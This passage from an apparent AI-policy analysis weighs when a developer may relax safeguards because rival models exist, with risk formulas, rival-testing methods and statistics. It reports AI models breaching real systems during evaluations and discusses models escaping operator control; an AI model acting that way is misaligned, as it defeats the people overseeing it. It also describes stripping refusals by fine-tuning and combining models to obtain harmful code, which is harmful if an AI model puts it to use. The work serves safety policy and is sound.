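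The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

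If a lag of six to seven months also held for OpenAI's Astra model of September 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear in March or April 2027. This is only a projection, and Astra may be harder to match than earlier models. But a company that finds no comparable open model when it releases its own could easily find one six months later. Its model would then add almost no risk under a post-AI baseline, though it would still add as much as before under a 2023 baseline.

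These figures also count against relaxing safeguards too early. A company with one of the most capable models will usually have several months in which no open-weight model matches it. During that period, the claim that attackers can download an equivalent is probably wrong.

### The right baseline for a relaxation

Since ΔR compares two versions of the present world, both with the rival's model in them, it uses a post-AI baseline. But the company can also report its results against a fixed pre-AI baseline. Write B for the risk in that earlier world. Then:

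ΔR = [R(safeguards relaxed) − B] − [R(safeguards kept) − B]

ΔR is the same for any fixed baseline, because B cancels. Suppose expected deaths were 80 a year before modern AI, are 100 now, and would be 101 after the relaxation. Relative to the pre-AI world, keeping the safeguards adds 20 deaths a year and relaxing them adds 21. Relative to today, the figures are 0 and 1, so ΔR is 1 with either baseline. If the company publishes all three totals, outsiders can see that expected deaths would rise from the pre-AI 80 to 101, which they couldn't learn from ΔR alone.

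*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also points out that a baseline with current AI systems might include the company's own models or only its competitors'. When a company wants to relax its safeguards, the baseline should include its own model with the safeguards that its policy normally requires. Otherwise, a company that relaxed its monitoring last year could treat that as normal and leave last year's added risk out of this year's estimate.

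It is also unclear whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. If it does, companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect each other to. Suppose companies A and B each relax their safeguards because they predict that the other will soon sell an unprotected model. Both predictions then come true, although neither company would have relaxed its safeguards first if it had waited for evidence. A company can avoid this by counting only models that attackers can already use.

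The same paper recommends expressing an increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This matters even more when the baseline moves. Ten extra deaths a year are a 10% increase if the baseline is 100 deaths, but only 1% if a rival's release has raised it to 1,000. A company that limited itself to a 5% increase could therefore add 50 deaths a year after the rival's release, compared with 5 before it.

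### Two ways to misjudge a rival

Once the company has chosen a baseline, it must check that the rival's model belongs in it, by confirming that the model has crossed the relevant capability threshold and that its safeguards are really weaker. Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned that a company will overestimate the rival model's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards. Either mistake could lead the company to relax its own safeguards when attackers have no equally useful alternative.

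If a company makes the opposite errors, underestimating the rival's model or crediting it with safeguards that do not work, it will keep protections that achieve less than it thinks. It will use computing power unnecessarily, and its filters may turn away legitimate users, but it will not have made misuse of its own model any easier. Under the zero-increase rule, doubt about the rival is therefore a reason to keep the safeguards. Under the small-increase rule, the company could accept some doubt, as long as the possible error is small compared with the tolerance.

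Even with full access to its own model, a company can be unsure how dangerous it is. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with the stricter protections it calls ASL-3 while it was still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A cautious company assumes that its own model is dangerous until it has ruled this out, but it should not assume the same of a rival's model if the assumption would justify weaker safeguards. It may therefore have to treat two equally uncertain models differently.

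Two models can also exceed the same threshold and still differ greatly in ability. If a rival's model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and the company's own model can also help an expert design a new one, both may exceed the threshold for novices. But an attacker who wants a new pathogen still gains little from the rival's model. So the company has to compare the rival's model with its own as well as with the threshold.

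### Testing an open-weight rival

An open-weight model is much easier to check because the company can download it and run any test it likes. Standard tests only prompt the model as released, so they give a lower bound on what it could do in the worst case. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends simulating an attacker who modifies the weights, for example by training the model further on harmful material. The results give a better idea of what somebody could eventually do with the model.

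These tests also settle much of the question about safeguards. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's training to refuse, and an attacker can have the model write them. Most attackers don't need to do this themselves, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for others to download. The strength of the original model's refusals therefore matters little.

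Safeguards last longer when developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The framework cites studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched after training. A company should therefore not assume that every open-weight model is unprotected, and should try to retrain the rival model before claiming that it is. It should also test the model with search tools and documents, since filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it.

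Outside organisations can test open-weight models without the developer's help. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such a result is better evidence about a specific danger than a high score for general ability.

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, but that it was far behind the leading US models at these tasks. One part of the evaluation used 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to measure how far each model got towards a working exploit. The developer of a leading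 US model therefore can't treat Kimi K3 as an equivalent source of help, despite its weak safeguards. The results would support relaxing safeguards only for a model considerably less capable than the leading US models, and only in cybersecurity.

Direct access does not remove all the errors. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A company that relied on public scores could therefore overrate an open rival. The post also says that evaluators who use outside hosting services may get a degraded version of the model and so underrate it.

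The newsletter Interconnects finds that CAISI's choice of benchmarks greatly affects its overall ranking and can exaggerate the gap, while Epoch AI's index has shown a fairly steady gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model. Interconnects adds that both organisations use simple, standard setups, without the specialised coding software that developers train their models to use. Attackers will use whatever software works best, so the company should test each model with the tools that suit it.

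A developer may delay releasing the weights of an "open" model. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the first stages, a rival could not have truthfully said that anyone could download the model.

### Judging a closed rival

A closed rival keeps its model's weights secret and offers the model only through its own service, which the company can use as a customer. If the model answers dangerous questions fully and correctly, that is good evidence that it is capable and that its refusals are weak. A refusal is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

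A rival model that answers may still have other safeguards. Its developer might review conversations afterwards and close the accounts of suspicious users, or watch for patterns that a short test doesn't produce. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some measures secret for reasons of competition, security or confidentiality. They add that different methods can achieve equivalent protection, so a missing filter is weak evidence that the model is unprotected. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, so they probably can't measure a rival's.

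The rival's published reports help, but they may be incomplete or use tests that the company cannot reproduce. Companies also advertise what their models can do, and may exaggerate. A claim of expert-level ability in biology, for example, may not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon. The company should also check whether the model's safeguards were on when a published result was produced. Results with safeguards on may understate what the model can do, and results without them do not show how well it is protected.

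Government institutes and other outside evaluators have less commercial interest in the result, and a developer may trust them with access that it would refuse to a competitor. Companies can also cooperate directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on safety evaluations in 2025, and Williams and colleagues mention that this could support an assessment of a rival. The usefulness of such a test depends on the tester's access. A tester who receives the model without its filters can measure its capabilities, but needs the finished product and information about what happens behind it to judge the safeguards. Cooperation is voluntary, and a developer with careless practices has the least reason to agree to it.

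The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or in private, to let others judge the current standard. Without such an arrangement, much more remains hidden about a closed rival than about an open-weight one:

| What the company needs to know | Open-weight rival | Closed rival |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do without safeguards | It can retrain the model and test it | Mostly hidden, unless the rival grants special access |
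| Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | It can test this, but users can remove the refusals | It can test the public service |
| Whether anybody monitors its use | Nobody does when users run it on their own computers | Mostly hidden |
| Whether attackers could obtain the weights | They can download them | Mostly hidden |
| How long the findings remain valid | Indefinitely for existing copies, since nobody can recall them | Until the rival changes the model or its safeguards |

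### The evidence to collect

Before a company relies on a rival's model, it should have the following in writing:

- the date of the baseline, the models and tools in it, and a second estimate against a fixed pre-AI baseline
- the exact version of the rival's model, when it became available and who can use it
- results for both models on the same tests in the relevant area of danger, with suitable tools for each
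- for an open-weight model, results after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards and bring out its full ability
- for a closed model, separate evidence about refusals, monitoring, restrictions on access and the security of the weights
- confirmation from a qualified evaluator outside the company
- a list of what the company could not find out, and whether a wrong guess on any of these points would change the decision

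The most common mistakes tend to favour relaxing safeguards. A company may treat an announcement as a release, or a high general score as proof of a specific dangerous ability. It may trick the rival's model into one harmful answer and conclude that the model has no effective safeguards, although the company's own model might fail the same test. It may also assume that the rival does no monitoring because it finds no public description of any.

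Incentives partly explain these mistakes. Safeguards are costly, so a company gains if it concludes that its rival is dangerous. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safeguards or underestimate their competitors', and that commercial pressure can strengthen these biases. Even sincere staff may examine a convenient result less closely than an inconvenient one.

A company can guard against this by deciding before the tests which results would rule out relaxing its safeguards. It can also give the assessment to people whose bonuses and deadlines don't depend on the outcome, and have them attack both its own model and the rival's with the same methods for the same number of hours. If the attacks succeed equally often on both models, the company has not shown that the rival's refusals are weaker.

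## Working out whether total risk would rise

Even if a company confirms that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected, the company's safeguards may still prevent harm. Some attackers may not use the rival's model, and some kinds of harm don't involve an attacker.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks from general-purpose AI into three categories: misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI system; malfunctions, in which the system itself fails or behaves harmfully; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. For this decision it helps to divide malfunctions into accidents, such as bad medical advice, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The rival's model reduces the usefulness of the company's safeguards against misuse much more than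 against the other dangers.

### Three conditions for misuse

The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest for misuse, because an attacker can choose between models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a model that is cheap and accessible for a state intelligence service may be expensive and inaccessible for a lone amateur.

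Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which total misuse risk would stay the same if a company lowered its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, and they add that the list may be incomplete.

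Attackers may not know that a dangerous model is available, particularly if nobody has published what it can do, and may instead choose a famous model that is less useful to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that sold what it called discounted access to Claude, Anthropic's model, while secretly sending its customers' requests to a different one. The customers had chosen Claude by name, and at least some of them probably never noticed the difference. A company with a well-known model should therefore expect some attackers to try it first. If the company announces that it has relaxed its safeguards, as OpenAI's policy would require, attackers can read the announcement too.

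Switching models is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder. The attacker may need powerful computers and may have to fit the model into other software. Open models are sometimes nearly as capable as closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test from August 2025 in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. Open models also appeal to attackers because the developer cannot monitor their use or withdraw access.

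Skilled groups seem to switch easily between models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google's threat researchers found a China-linked espionage group using a tool that could send its work to Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Other attackers go to considerable trouble to reach a hosted model. Anthropic describes criminals who steal customers' access credentials or buy them from brokers, and a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen credentials. These attackers would have less reason to steal if free open models served them equally well. The open models may have been worse, but a stolen account also gives attackers free computing power and hides their identity.

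Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so attackers were still using Claude when other models were available. Anthropic cannot tell what share of all attackers these users made up, because it cannot count people who only used a rival's model.

All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its less protected models. The exception was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says the safeguards on its most capable models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have given up on those models and used weaker ones, or they may have misused the most capable models without Anthropic detecting it. If the safeguards drove attackers away, relaxing the safeguards could bring them back.

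### What an attacker gains from a second model

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that people can misuse two models together even if each is safe on its own. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that complied but often did the work badly. In one experiment, which called for working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while each alone succeeded in at most about 3%.

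The gain was smaller when the weaker model was already fairly good at the task. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases alone and in 50% with Claude 3 Opus. For scripts meant for hacking, the best pair succeeded in 22% of cases, compared with 11% for the best single model. The group also tested explicit images of people in unrealistic settings. Two image models together produced a suitable picture 30% of the time, while neither exceeded 2% alone.

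These results come from models that are far out of date. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the code, and an AI model also wrote the tasks. The researchers did not try exhaustively to get around the capable models' refusals, and doing so might have worked better than combining models on some tasks. So the experiments are good evidence that the effect exists, but not of how large it is today.

They also do not measure ΔR, the change in total risk from relaxing the safeguards. Claude 3 Opus kept its refusals, and the attacker used it only for harmless parts of the work. The gain from combining models is therefore available whether or not the safeguards are relaxed, so it cancels out of ΔR. Relaxing refusals raises total risk only if attackers can then get help from the company's model that they could not get from the rival's model or by asking the company's model harmless questions.

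Whether attackers can do more with two models than with one depends on how the models differ. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker with several copies of one model is in the same position as an attacker with a single copy. But models with the same overall ability may have different specialities, or access to different tools and information. One might be better at chemistry and the other at writing software, and relaxing safeguards would then let attackers use the better model for each part of a task.

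*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports later tests, on biology questions, that paired leading closed models with open models of similar ability. The gains were generally smaller than with a much weaker open model, but still significant, and they varied by pair. GPT-5 did not measurably improve the score of the open model Qwen3-235B, while Gemini 2.5 raised it by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6. A company would therefore have to test its own model with a particular rival of similar strength before concluding that it adds nothing.

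Attackers find it convenient to use more than one model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes people with Chinese-language accounts who used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing that they wanted to run on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had banned an attacker Anthropic had recently reported. But OpenAI mostly saw attackers improving tactics they already had, and nobody measured how much more often their attacks succeeded as a result.

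### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how these conditions affect ΔR. Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack N = 100 times a year. In a share a = 80% of the attempts, the attacker already gets help from the rival's model. The other attackers try the company's model instead. They have a 5% chance of getting help from it with the safeguards in place and a 50% chance after the relaxation. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time with a model's help and 0.1% of the time without it.

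For now, assume that a second model adds nothing for attackers who already use the rival's. The expected number of successful attacks each year is then:

| Attempts | Number | Successes with safeguards kept | Successes with safeguards relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rival's model | 80 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Without the rival's model | 20 | 0.029 | 0.110 |
| All | 100 | 0.829 | 0.910 |

The whole increase comes from the 20 attempts without the rival's model:

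ΔR = N(1 − a)(0.50 − 0.05)(0.01 − 0.001) = 100 × 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.009 = 0.081

This is about one extra successful attack every twelve years, an increase of nearly 10%. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, ΔR would be 81 expected deaths a year. The relaxation would fail the zero-increase rule, and the small-increase rule would permit it only if the tolerance ε were at least 81 expected deaths a year.

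ΔR is a product, so it is zero only if one of its factors is zero. In this example, people attempt attacks, the relaxation makes help easier to get, and help makes success more likely. The only factor that could still be zero is (1 − a), which requires a = 100%, meaning that every attacker already uses the rival's model. If a company shows that most attackers have an alternative, it has shown that ΔR is smaller, but not that it is zero.

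Now suppose instead that a second model does help a little, and that attackers who get help from both succeed 1.1% of the time. In the 80 attempts with the rival's model, the relaxation raises the chance of also getting the company's help by 45 percentage points. This adds:

100 × 0.8 × 0.45 × (0.011 − 0.010) = 0.036

ΔR is now 0.117. The next table shows how the result changes with a, the share of attempts that already involve the rival's model.

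| Share already using the rival's model | ΔR if a second model adds nothing | ΔR if using both gives 1.1% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 80% | 0.081 | 0.117 |
| 95% | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.045 |

As the rival's model spreads, fewer attackers depend on the company for help, but more can combine the two models. Even if every attacker uses the rival's model, ΔR is still 0.045. In this example, ΔR is zero only if all attackers already use the rival's model and none would gain from using a second one.

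### Which attackers remain

The success rates in the main formula are those of the attackers who do not use the rival's model, who may differ from the average attacker. If they are so unskilled that a model's help raises their chance of success only from 0.01% to 0.1%, ΔR falls from 0.081 to 0.0081. A company that used figures for skilled attackers would then overestimate the added risk. It could also underestimate it if the remaining attackers are the ones a model helps most.

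Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, arrives at a similar formula for the decision to release a model openly. By a given date, an open release adds q(1 − a) to a group's expected capability. Here q is how much the model would help the group, and a is the chance that its members would have found an adequate substitute by then anyway. Commey assumes that this chance grows over time:

a = 1 − e^(−λt)

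In this formula, t is the time in years and λ is the rate at which members of the group find substitutes. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year. At that rate, 61% of them would have a substitute after one year, 85% after two and 94% after three. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The rate is assumed, so these percentages illustrate the pattern rather than estimate how fast real attackers find substitutes.

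Opportunistic attackers have few ways to find a substitute, so λ is close to zero for them and they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Some of their alternatives may also be inadequate. For instance, a rival's model might be able to find security flaws but not carry out a break-in by itself. A company should therefore estimate *a* separately for each group of attackers and each kind of help.

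Attackers without a substitute may still do harm, even if they are amateurs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and found no consistent pattern in whether AI gave more help to low-level or high-level attackers. These results don't support ignoring amateurs, though the paper warns that its exact figures are too tentative to use in decisions.

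The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed at 100. If the relaxation led people to make five more attempts a year, each with a 50% chance of getting help, it would add another 0.0275 successful attacks a year. The expected damage from a successful attack might change too, because an attacker with better help could aim at a larger target.

### Help for defenders

Relaxing a safeguard could also lower total risk by helping defenders. Organisations with few resources may be unable to get a capable AI model elsewhere, while sophisticated adversaries can. In Commey's model, restricting access then delays these defenders more than the adversaries. If the AI model would be equally useful to both groups, releasing it openly adds more to the defenders' capability than to the adversaries'.

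In the worked example, the relaxation raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.829 to 0.910. To cancel this increase, defenders who benefit from the relaxation would have to prevent about 9% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The relaxation would then meet the zero-increase rule, even though 20% of attempts do not involve the rival's model.

This argument is probably more plausible for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. A defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw within days, but someone who learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot protect a population that quickly. Commey also stresses that opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh an advantage for defenders. A company could often get the same benefit with less risk by relaxing the safeguards only for verified defenders.

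### Accidents

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a risky model. As examples, Williams and colleagues mention models that worsen users' mental health, assist suicide attempts or give harmful health advice. Nobody looks for a model that gives dangerously wrong advice the way an attacker looks for one that will help, so the rival's model doesn't make the company's safeguards against accidents redundant.

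Suppose a company has 10 million users, and its model causes one serious accident a year per million users with safeguards and three without. A rival's model also causes three per million. If the company removes its safeguards, it adds 20 accidents a year, whether the rival has one million users or a hundred million, because the accidents among the company's users are separate from those among the rival's.

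ΔR could still be zero or less if the relaxation drew enough people away from the rival. Strict refusals sometimes annoy ordinary users, who may leave for a more permissive and more dangerous model. Suppose a slight relaxation raises the company's rate from 1 to 1.2 accidents per million users a year. Its existing 10 million users would then suffer two more accidents. Each million people who switch from the rival would suffer 1.2 accidents instead of 3, or 1.8 fewer, so total risk would fall if more than about 1.1 million people switched.

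This argument for a small relaxation is reasonable, but it depends on where the new users come from. Each million new users who would otherwise have used no AI model add 1.2 accidents. The argument also fails if the company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, because people who switch are then no safer than before and the company's existing users are less safe.

Some systemic risks may also grow with use. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how institutions that deploy models trained on similar data can all react in the same way, which makes markets more volatile in times of stress. If weaker safeguards let more institutions use a model for such work, its similarity to the rival's model could add to this volatility. Two models that fail in the same way may therefore increase systemic risk even if they are close substitutes for an attacker.

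### Loss of control

A rival's poorly controlled model does not make the company's own model any easier to control. If each carries a risk of escaping its operators, the company adds a new source of danger when it weakens its controls. Williams and colleagues give the example of one model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and note that two such models could double the probability. If the two events are independent, the exact chance of at least one is:

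1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The company's model may have carried some risk before the relaxation. Write p for the rival's risk, and c₀ and c₁ for the company's risk before and after. The chance of at least one loss of control then rises by:

ΔR = (1 − p)(c₁ − c₀)

Here ΔR is a probability, so the company would multiply it by the expected harm to compare it with other risks. If the rival's risk is 1% and the company's rises from 0.1% to 1%, ΔR is about 0.89 percentage points. The rival's model makes ΔR only 1% smaller than the rise in the company's own risk, compared with 80% smaller in the misuse example. ΔR is zero only if the relaxation leaves the company's own risk unchanged, or if the rival's model is certain to cause the catastrophe anyway.

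The two risks may not be independent. Developers use similar data and methods, so a hidden flaw in one model may also exist in the other. If both models failed in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure would stay at 1%, but both would fail together, which could cause more harm than one failure.

Interaction between the models could raise the risk above 1.99%. Williams and colleagues point out that if several poorly controlled models escaped, they might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns more generally that safe components can form an unsafe combination, so testing each system separately is not enough. There is too little evidence to estimate reliably how likely this is for escaped models.

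Recent incidents show that each developer has its own containment problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These were limited incidents during tests, not catastrophes, but OpenAI's failure to contain its model did not make Anthropic's containment less important.

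Relaxing a safeguard may not affect the risk of losing control of a model. If a company weakens only a filter on biology questions, the model is probably no more likely to escape. A monitoring system, however, may detect both malicious users and a model that acts on its own initiative, so a company that reduces monitoring because a rival doesn't monitor for misuse could weaken its protection against both.

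### Staying more protective than the rival

Total risk can rise even when a company meets OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than its rival. In the worked example, attackers always get help from the rival's model and get help half the time from the company's relaxed model, but ΔR is still 0.081.

The company could go much further. If its model helped in 99% of cases, it would still be slightly more protective than the rival, and ΔR would be:

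100 × 0.2 × (0.99 − 0.05) × 0.009 = 0.169

Removing the safeguards altogether would give 0.171, so in this case the condition prevents almost none of the possible increase. It would prevent more if the rival had fairly good safeguards of its own.

The condition does not guarantee a zero increase because it compares the company's new safeguards with the rival's, while ΔR depends on how far the company's safeguards have fallen from their previous level. The rival's safeguards make no difference to the 20 attackers who do not use the rival's model, or to accidents among the company's users. A company whose accident rate rises from 1 to 2.9 per million users is still safer than a rival at 3, but its 10 million users suffer 19 more accidents a year.

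The condition is also not necessary to keep misuse from increasing. If every attacker already used the rival's model and gained nothing from a second one, the company could remove its safeguards against misuse without adding any misuse risk, even though it would no longer be more protective than the rival.

OpenAI does not claim that the condition about the rival is sufficient. Its clause also contains a separate test of added risk, so a company that met only the condition about the rival would still have to estimate ΔR.

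### When a zero increase is plausible

A company has to add up the effects on every type of risk, since one safeguard may protect against several. A relaxation that adds no misuse risk still fails the zero-increase rule if it causes more accidents, unless risk falls enough elsewhere to make up for them.

| Type of risk | Effect of the rival's model | When a zero increase is plausible |
|---|---|---|
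| Misuse | Gives some attackers an alternative to the company's model | All likely attackers already use an equivalent model and gain nothing from a second, or the relaxation helps defenders enough to make up for the added attacks |
| Accidents | Harms its own users but does not protect the company's | The safeguard does not affect accidents, or a slight relaxation draws enough users away from a more dangerous rival |
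| Loss of control | Adds a separate source of danger and may interact with the company's model | The safeguard plays no part in controlling the model or detecting that it is acting on its own |
| Systemic risks | May fail in the same way as the company's model | The relaxation does not lead to wider use of the model or greater dependence on it |

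## Telling no increase from a small one

A company may have good reasons to believe that relaxing a safeguard would add no risk, but the zero-increase rule requires it to show this. Every measurement has some error, so it can't distinguish an increase smaller than that error from no increase. The company therefore has to decide how small an increase it will treat as none, which makes the zero-increase rule much closer in practice to a rule that allows a small increase.

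### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose a company gives 50 people its model with the safeguards on and another 50 a version with relaxed safeguards, and asks everyone to do a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Three people succeed in the first group and six in the second. If relaxing the safeguards made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in four. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The company could truthfully report that it found no significant increase, even though twice as many people succeeded with the relaxed safeguards.

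A result like this is expected if the relaxation is harmless, but also if the study is too small to detect the harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, therefore warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence that two methods are equivalent. This mistake also rewards companies for testing fewer people, since smaller studies are more likely to miss a real difference.

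The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example in which an evaluator runs 520 test prompts, gets no harmful answers, and wants to know whether the model gives such answers once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. This result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally probable would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. For the result to be only one-twentieth as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, the evaluator would need about 6,000 prompts without a harmful answer, or about 60,000 if both rates were ten times lower.

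### What a non-inferiority test can show

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works about as well as the usual one. They use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least a stated margin, rather than the usual assumption that the treatments are equal. They reject that starting assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data.

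Researchers usually run the test by calculating a confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new treatment passes if even the worst value in the interval is within the margin. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive, as *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains.

The CAP-IT trial tested lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, with a margin of 8 percentage points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports that the trial found a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The trial easily passed at 8 points and would have passed at 4, but it would have failed at 3. The researchers showed that the new treatment was not much worse, but they did not show that it was no worse at all.

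A company could test a relaxation in the same way. Both groups would have the rival's model, and one group would also have the company's model with the safeguards kept, while the other had the relaxed version. If the relaxation truly makes no difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

Here p is the success rate with the safeguards kept, and m is the margin. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of passing a relaxation whose true increase equals the margin. The 0.842 gives a harmless relaxation an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. With a success rate of 5%, the formula gives:

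| Margin, in percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 235 |
| 2 | about 1,470 |
| 1 | about 5,900 |
| 0.5 | about 23,500 |
| 0.1 | about 587,000 |
| 0 | no finite number |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample size a study needs. At a margin of zero the formula divides by zero, and no study is large enough. If the relaxation makes no difference, the estimates from repeated studies scatter around zero, and the upper limit of the interval is above zero in 95% of them. A larger study brings that limit closer to zero but is no more likely to bring it below zero.

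When the margin is zero, a relaxation that leaves the success rate unchanged has only a 5% chance of passing the test. To have a better chance, it must lower the rate, which it might do by helping defenders. If the true rate fell from 5% to 4%, about 5,300 people per group would usually be enough to show the drop.

These numbers are optimistic. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a stricter 2.5% error, at which the company would need about 300 people per group for a 5-point margin and about 7,500 for a 1-point margin. Even at 5% error, if the relaxation truly added half a point, the company would need nearly 25,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin.

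A 1-point margin may also be too generous. If people attempt 100 attacks a year, it allows almost one more to succeed, or almost 1,000 expected deaths if each successful attack kills 1,000 people. In the previous section's worked example, relaxing the safeguards raised the number of successful attacks from 0.829 to 0.910 per 100 attempts. A company would need about 155,000 people in each group to rule out an increase that small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that approving, running and interpreting even an ordinary study of this kind could take weeks to months.

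Automated tests are much cheaper, and a company can easily run 155,000 prompts. It would then know precisely how often each version gives a harmful answer. But it would still have to estimate how many harmful answers lead to a successful attack, and the error in that estimate could be far larger than the error it removed by running more prompts.

Some researchers report the tightest margin their data support instead of choosing one, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This shows what a study has ruled out, but not whether the remaining possible increase is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds" rather than proof of equivalence. A company could pass every time by looking at its interval first and then choosing a margin just outside it.

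### A trial that found no significant uplift

One large randomized trial has tested whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off.

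The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but gave them no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

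Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could not show that AI adds nothing.

The results are consistent with a wide range of effects. Newcombe's method, a standard calculation for the difference between two percentages, gives a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points fewer completions with AI to about 7 points more. That range includes a doubling of the internet group's rate. With the 5% one-sided error used in the table above, the upper limit is about 5.4 points, so the trial would have narrowly failed a non-inferiority test even with a 5-point margin. It came close to passing only because the AI group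 happened to do slightly worse than the internet group.

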